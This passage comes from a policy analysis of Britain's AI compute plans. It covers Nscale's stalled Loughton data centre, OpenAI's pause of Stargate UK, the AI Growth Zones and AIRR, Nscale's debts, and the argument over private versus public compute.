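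That may not have mattered for the first phase. If each chip at Cobalt Park needed as much power as Nscale had planned for at Loughton, the first 8,000 would take about 17 MW. An operator could conceivably have fitted them into existing halls, if enough of the park's 35 MW was free. The full 31,000 would need about 67 MW, nearly twice the whole park's capacity, and therefore new buildings. A company that meant to reach that number soon would have applied for permission.

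The Growth Zone brought no new building plans. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a blog post, draws on a freedom of information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. The request established that up to £20 billion of the investment advertised for the zone was DSIT's estimate of what it would cost to use the available electricity, and nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the zone existed, and no more were planned. EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report and criticises the programme, but the description of the £20 billion comes from DSIT.

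OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It had been due to consider renting the first chips in the first quarter of that year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes its statement that it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. OpenAI and Nscale may not have agreed terms either. Briefly's *OpenAI's flagship UK data centre hits the buffers* mentions continuing commercial negotiations between them, but it is a digest of a news report and therefore thin evidence.

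Some coverage made the project sound more solid than it was. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* valued it at the total of all the investments the government had announced alongside the Technology Prosperity Deal.

The Guardian reported in July that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site, which was probably Cobalt Park. The scaffolding yard was a separate site at Loughton, intended for Microsoft. Many companies rent computing power without inspecting the building, but OpenAI was helping to launch a national project at Cobalt Park, and a visit would have been an easy way to find out how much of it existed.

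### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's complaint about energy is well founded. The Commons Library cites research by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and more than in other European markets. A company pays for electricity for as long as the data centre runs, so a gap that large could easily determine where it puts its chips.

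High electricity prices would explain a decision never to start the project better than they explain why OpenAI lost interest between September 2025 and the following April. British electricity was already expensive in September. Costs had risen by April, according to Computer Weekly, but OpenAI must have known about most of the price gap when it announced the project, and it chose a site in a zone where the government was promising cheaper power.

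OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant, but Computer Weekly and TechRadar both point to copyright. The government originally intended to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works under an exemption. After a backlash led by musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa, it adopted a holding position without the exemption in late March. OpenAI paused Stargate UK about a fortnight later, which fits the copyright explanation.

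The substance of the copyright dispute fits less well, because the dispute is about training models and OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a way to run its models in Britain. A ban on training with British novels would not stop a company from using chips in Tyneside to answer a British hospital's questions. OpenAI might have wanted the freedom to train there later, or have taken the government's reversal as a sign of how it would treat AI companies in general. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who wants an AI Bill, complained that by "ducking" the copyright question the government had left everyone in limbo.

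Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" for OpenAI to cite regulation, given Europe's rules and similar copyright issues there. He suspected the real reasons were energy costs, wider economic risks and overstretched global plans. His comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because EU law lets companies mine published works unless the owner opts out. But he is right that OpenAI has had to accept a great deal of regulation elsewhere in Europe.

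Bill McCluggage, the government's deputy chief information officer until 2012, thought the pause looked calculated. He accepted that energy prices and copyright were real concerns but considered them "unlikely to be the whole story". OpenAI was preparing to go public, and he expected it to be reducing its risks while infrastructure costs rose and the returns from AI remained uncertain. He also suggested it might be pressing ministers for clearer support. Bloomberg likewise reported the pause alongside OpenAI's efforts to rein in ambitious spending plans before its listing.

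Spending restraint best explains the timing, and energy costs help explain why Britain was among the places affected. A company looking for savings will start with projects that are expensive to run and cheap to abandon. Stargate UK would have been expensive to run, and OpenAI could abandon it cheaply because it had promised only to explore the project. Copyright probably mattered least. However, none of the outside commentators had seen OpenAI's accounts, and the company has not confirmed McCluggage's interpretation.

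Stargate UK has shown no public sign of restarting, but OpenAI has not given up on Britain. EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI had bid, along with Amazon and Google, to develop a data centre at the former Redcar steelworks, about 40 miles south of Cobalt Park. Amazon is the favourite. The site is projected to have 1.4 GW of power in 2029 and 3.2 GW in 2032, far more than Cobalt Park or Loughton could offer. A bid commits OpenAI to little, but it suggests that British regulation does not rule out a project, and that a large enough supply of electricity can partly make up for its price.

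### What remains of the 58,640 GPUs

Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 54,040 of Nscale's 58,640 GPUs, so 92 per cent were tied to customers that have since left or paused. Only the 4,600 meant for Nvidia's own cloud service remain. Nscale may find other tenants, but at Loughton they would face the same wait for power.

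## How far national compute goals depend on private cloud companies

The UK government's Compute Roadmap leaves the vast majority of Britain's future computing capacity to private companies, which would build it to meet commercial demand. Britain could therefore fall short of the 6 GW forecast if companies like Microsoft and OpenAI prefer to put their chips elsewhere, without any decision by ministers.

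One departure makes little difference to the 6 GW total, of which Loughton's initial 50 MW was 0.8 per cent. But in November 2026 the Commons Library still put the country's data centre capacity at about 2 GW, the same rounded figure that the Roadmap implied sixteen months earlier. The remaining 4 GW is equivalent to eighty sites of Loughton's initial size, to be built in about four years.

Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips for Microsoft at Loughton, a medium-sized site. Isambard-AI, the largest computer in the AIRR, has 5,448 older ones. The AIRR is far too small to replace the planned private capacity if companies don't build it.

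### What public support buys

The government has several ways to get computing built in Britain. Only some of them let it decide afterwards who uses the chips.

| Form of support | Public money | Who chooses the users |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR supercomputers | Over £1 billion for the whole AIRR expansion | The government and the bodies it appoints |
| Cloud capacity for the AIRR | Up to £250 million | The government, while the contract lasts |
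| AI Growth Zones | £5 million a zone, plus energy discounts in some | The data centre's owner and its customers |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | The unit, for its own share of the AIRR |
| National Wealth Fund | Varies by deal | The company, unless the terms require otherwise |

The AIRR offers the kind of control Clifford had in mind. In the Roadmap, the government guaranteed capacity to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, and planned calls for research proposals on national priorities such as fusion and medicine. It also promised to use the AIRR to respond quickly to public health threats and security emergencies.

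If the government owns its computers, it has to keep replacing them. In July 2025 most of Britain's public research computers were within 18 months of the end of their working lives. If the government rents cloud capacity instead, the supplier is responsible for replacing the hardware, but public control ends with the contract. The government intends to keep control of access to any AIRR machines that private partners build or operate. It also wants a range of suppliers, which should limit the damage if any one of them fails.

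By January 2026 the UK government had earmarked up to £250 million for AIRR cloud capacity. This is useful to researchers but small for this market. Anthropic's contract with Nscale alone is worth up to about $44.6 billion, well over a hundred times as much. Anthropic will therefore have more influence than the government on where a neocloud builds next.

The Sovereign AI Unit, which works with the state-owned British Business Bank, mainly backs companies and research. One of its first projects was an £8 million investment in OpenBind, a data set on how potential drugs bind to proteins. It also has partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, meant to secure their presence in Britain. The unit can award AIRR time to the companies it sponsors, which gives it control over a small amount of compute. It has too little money to buy control of a neocloud such as Nscale. At the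 $35 billion valuation attached to Nscale's planned share listing, the unit's whole £500 million would buy less than 2 per cent of the company.

The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, can lend to private projects or take stakes in them. When it lends, it could in principle require the borrower to reserve a share of the computing for public use. Without such a condition, it gets interest and a claim on the assets if the borrower defaults, but no say in who rents the chips.

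The government presented Nscale's British projects in 2025 as private investments and announced no grant, loan or public contract for the company alongside them. It is unclear whether Nscale has won any public work since, though this could be checked in the government's online register of contracts. Like Loughton, the plan that BT, Nscale and Nvidia formed in 2026 would produce only domestic compute unless a public body took some of the capacity.

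### The record of the AI Growth Zones

The government had designated five AI Growth Zones by January 2026: two in Wales, one in Scotland, one in North East England and one at Culham in Oxfordshire. It credited them with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and more than 15,000 jobs. It planned to add a few more, but the Commons Library still counted five in November.

The £28.2 billion total is strange because four months earlier the government had advertised up to £30 billion for the North East zone alone. Officials probably left out the £20 billion that DSIT had only estimated for that zone. If so, they were more careful with the newer figure, though it still consists mostly of pledges.

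Meeting the goals for the zones would not be enough to reach 6 GW. The Roadmap called for each major site to be able to serve at least 500 MW by 2030, and for at least one zone to exceed 1 GW. Five zones that only just met those goals would add 3 GW to the existing 2 GW, much of which is unsuited to AI, for a total of 5 GW. The remaining gigawatt would have to come from more zones, larger zones or about twenty sites the size of Loughton.

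Loughton lies outside all five AI Growth Zones, so it missed out on a faster grid connection, which was what it most needed. It also missed out on help from the AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit, a government team set up to "broker power, planning and offtake". The local council had less to gain too, because English councils with a zone keep all the growth in business rates there for 25 years, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament.

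Zone status might still not have saved the project. Cobalt Park was in a zone, and OpenAI paused Stargate UK anyway.

The government also missed its best opportunity to gain some control over private compute. Faster connections and cheaper power are very valuable to developers, so the government could have asked for something in return. For instance, reserving 5 per cent of a 500 MW site for the AIRR would yield 25 MW, half of Loughton's initial capacity. Developers would object to the cost, and some might go elsewhere. But the Roadmap proposed no reserved share, so the zones bring Britain more data centres without giving the state any right to use them.

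### CoreWeave's shorter route

CoreWeave, an American neocloud that also began in cryptocurrency mining, has done better in Britain than Nscale. It pledged £1 billion in 2024 and installed its chips in rented, existing data centres at Crawley in West Sussex and in London's Docklands. It did not have to buy land, construct a building or wait for a new grid connection, so it avoided most of the steps that held up Loughton.

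Renting space in an existing data centre turns ordinary capacity into AI capacity, but it adds no megawatts to the national total. The number of halls with enough power and cooling for dense racks of GPUs is also limited. For its next stage, CoreWeave is backing the AI Growth Zone in Lanarkshire, where the government expects a new micro-grid, a local electricity network, to help supply power. That project will face more of the difficulties Nscale has had.

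CoreWeave, an American company, supplied working AI chips in Britain while the "homegrown" Nscale was still planning its first British site, which weakens the case for a national champion. CoreWeave's data centres are no more sovereign than Nscale's Loughton site would have been, but British customers can rent chips in them.

### Whether Nscale can pay for its plans

*Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports preliminary figures from the 12 November version of Nscale's prospectus for a New York listing. Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 and lost $1.02 billion. Over the first nine months, it had revenue of $307.5 million and lost $1.69 billion. Its loss per dollar of revenue was about $7 in the first half, falling to about $4 in the third quarter. Heavy early losses are normal for a company that has to buy chips before it can rent them out.

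Nscale's debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $137.4 million at the end of June and $5.5 billion at the end of September. Neoclouds grow by borrowing on this scale, but Nscale must make its repayments whether or not its data centres open on time. The company told investors, "We will require additional capital to fund our business". Its campus for Anthropic alone needs at least $30 billion more, twelve times what Nscale pledged to spend in Britain.

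Nscale has $105.8 billion of contracts, but only about $6.4 billion of them are active. The other 94 per cent depends on capacity that Nscale has yet to bring into service. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* treats this as the main weakness in the company's case to investors. The contracts are also concentrated among two American customers. Microsoft's are worth $44 billion and Anthropic's up to $44.6 billion, which together make up about 84 per cent of the total if it includes both in full.

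Nscale's construction has lagged far behind its plans. A spring forecast, in documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for Nscale's fundraising and The Information saw, put revenue at $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming Nscale completed its purchase in West Virginia. To reach the 2026 figure, Nscale would have to earn nearly $1.2 billion in the last quarter, about seven times what it earned in the third. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that the company's Norwegian site has had leaks in the cooling system, regulatory trouble and a fire.

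Nscale also depends on Nvidia more than on any other investor or supplier. Nvidia committed $2 billion of the $3 billion or more that Nscale agreed to raise in September through convertible financing, which investors can later exchange for shares. Nscale warned in its prospectus that Nvidia still need not give it "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed the prospectus, and Dina reports that investors expect Nvidia to make fewer deals without him.

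Nscale's planned listing has not happened. On 10 November the Telegraph reported that executives were considering a delay until 2027, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney, relays 3 December reports that Nscale was considering listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March. It adds that Anthropic's contract could end early if Nscale fell behind on funding or construction.

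One advantage of leaving the work to private companies is that British taxpayers have little directly at stake. The danger for compute policy is that Nscale will spend its money elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* notes that the company had contracted for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips by March 2026, and about one in nine of them were to go to Loughton. Nscale must raise $30 billion for a customer with a deadline, so it has little reason to put scarce cash into the Essex site, which has no tenant and no power until the 2030s.

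### The argument over private supply

Clifford and the Starmer government made the main case for private supply. They argued that companies can raise sums the Treasury would never spend, that shareholders bear the loss if the chips become obsolete, and that the data centres are still in Britain and subject to British law.

Critics of that position want more public control. Koopman (2026) reports in *'Resilience or reliance'* that British technology executives asked the government in September 2026 for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, ten times the public compute budget in the Roadmap. Some of the executives presumably hope to supply what the money would buy, which is a reason to give their view less weight. Giacomelli (2026), in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, asks only for operational control of the AI behind public services. This would cost much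 less, since public services need only a fraction of the country's compute.

The evidence that private companies are faster is mixed. CoreWeave was fast, but Nscale's Loughton site had no customer and no electricity 22 months after it was announced. Isambard-AI, a public project, was running 22 months after the government announced it in September 2023. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nscale, because Isambard-AI uses only about a tenth of the power and Bristol's researchers did not need to find a tenant. Still, a small public project with a guaranteed budget can evidently be finished sooner than a large private one without a grid connection.

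British law applies to a data centre in Essex, as supporters of private supply maintain, but American law can apply too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order cloud companies within their jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. If Microsoft had run Azure on Nscale's chips at Loughton, Nscale's British registration would not have changed Microsoft's obligations. A British hospital would get more protection by renting directly from a British provider with no American parent, although Nscale's growing American business may give American courts some jurisdiction over it too.

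Public ownership would not end the UK's dependence on American chips. The AIRR's supercomputers also run on them, and the US government could restrict future supplies to public and private buyers alike. Critics who object to Nscale's dependence on Nvidia would have the same objection to a much larger AIRR, at least until another supplier makes comparable chips. But a public owner could keep using the machines it already had and decide who needed them most.

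The case for relying on private companies is weakest on that right to allocate. Its defenders can reply that Britain doesn't need to control all its compute, because the AIRR exists for national priorities and the market can serve everyone else. This is a good answer if the AIRR is big enough for a crisis, but the government has not said how much capacity a crisis would require. The economic benefits of relying on private companies are also smaller than the investment figures suggest. The Commons Library reports that a £10 billion data centre campus at Blyth in Northumberland should create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. A sensible compromise would be for private companies to build most of the capacity and for the state to buy guaranteed rights to a modest part of it.

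### What changed under Burnham

Starmer had begun to move towards more public support. In June 2026 he announced a sovereign compute strategy to help British AI start-ups, along with £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). Andy Burnham replaced him about six weeks later.

Burnham quickly scrapped DSIT, the department that had run compute policy and dealt with Nscale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, reports that Narayan, who had promoted Nscale's plans as a junior minister, now attends cabinet. AI thus gained more senior representation, while the rest of the technology brief was split across government. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes this split and a divided reaction from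 experts.

Burnham has so far kept to Starmer's approach to compute. The 6 GW figure and the five zones remain, and the Data Centre Covenant offers private developers more help with electricity without asking for a share of their computing. It is unclear how much of the June strategy has survived the reorganisation. The executives' request for £20 billion, two months after Burnham took office, suggests that they did not think it was enough. They may have a long wait, because Burnham's declared priorities of the cost of living, regional devolution and social care all need money.
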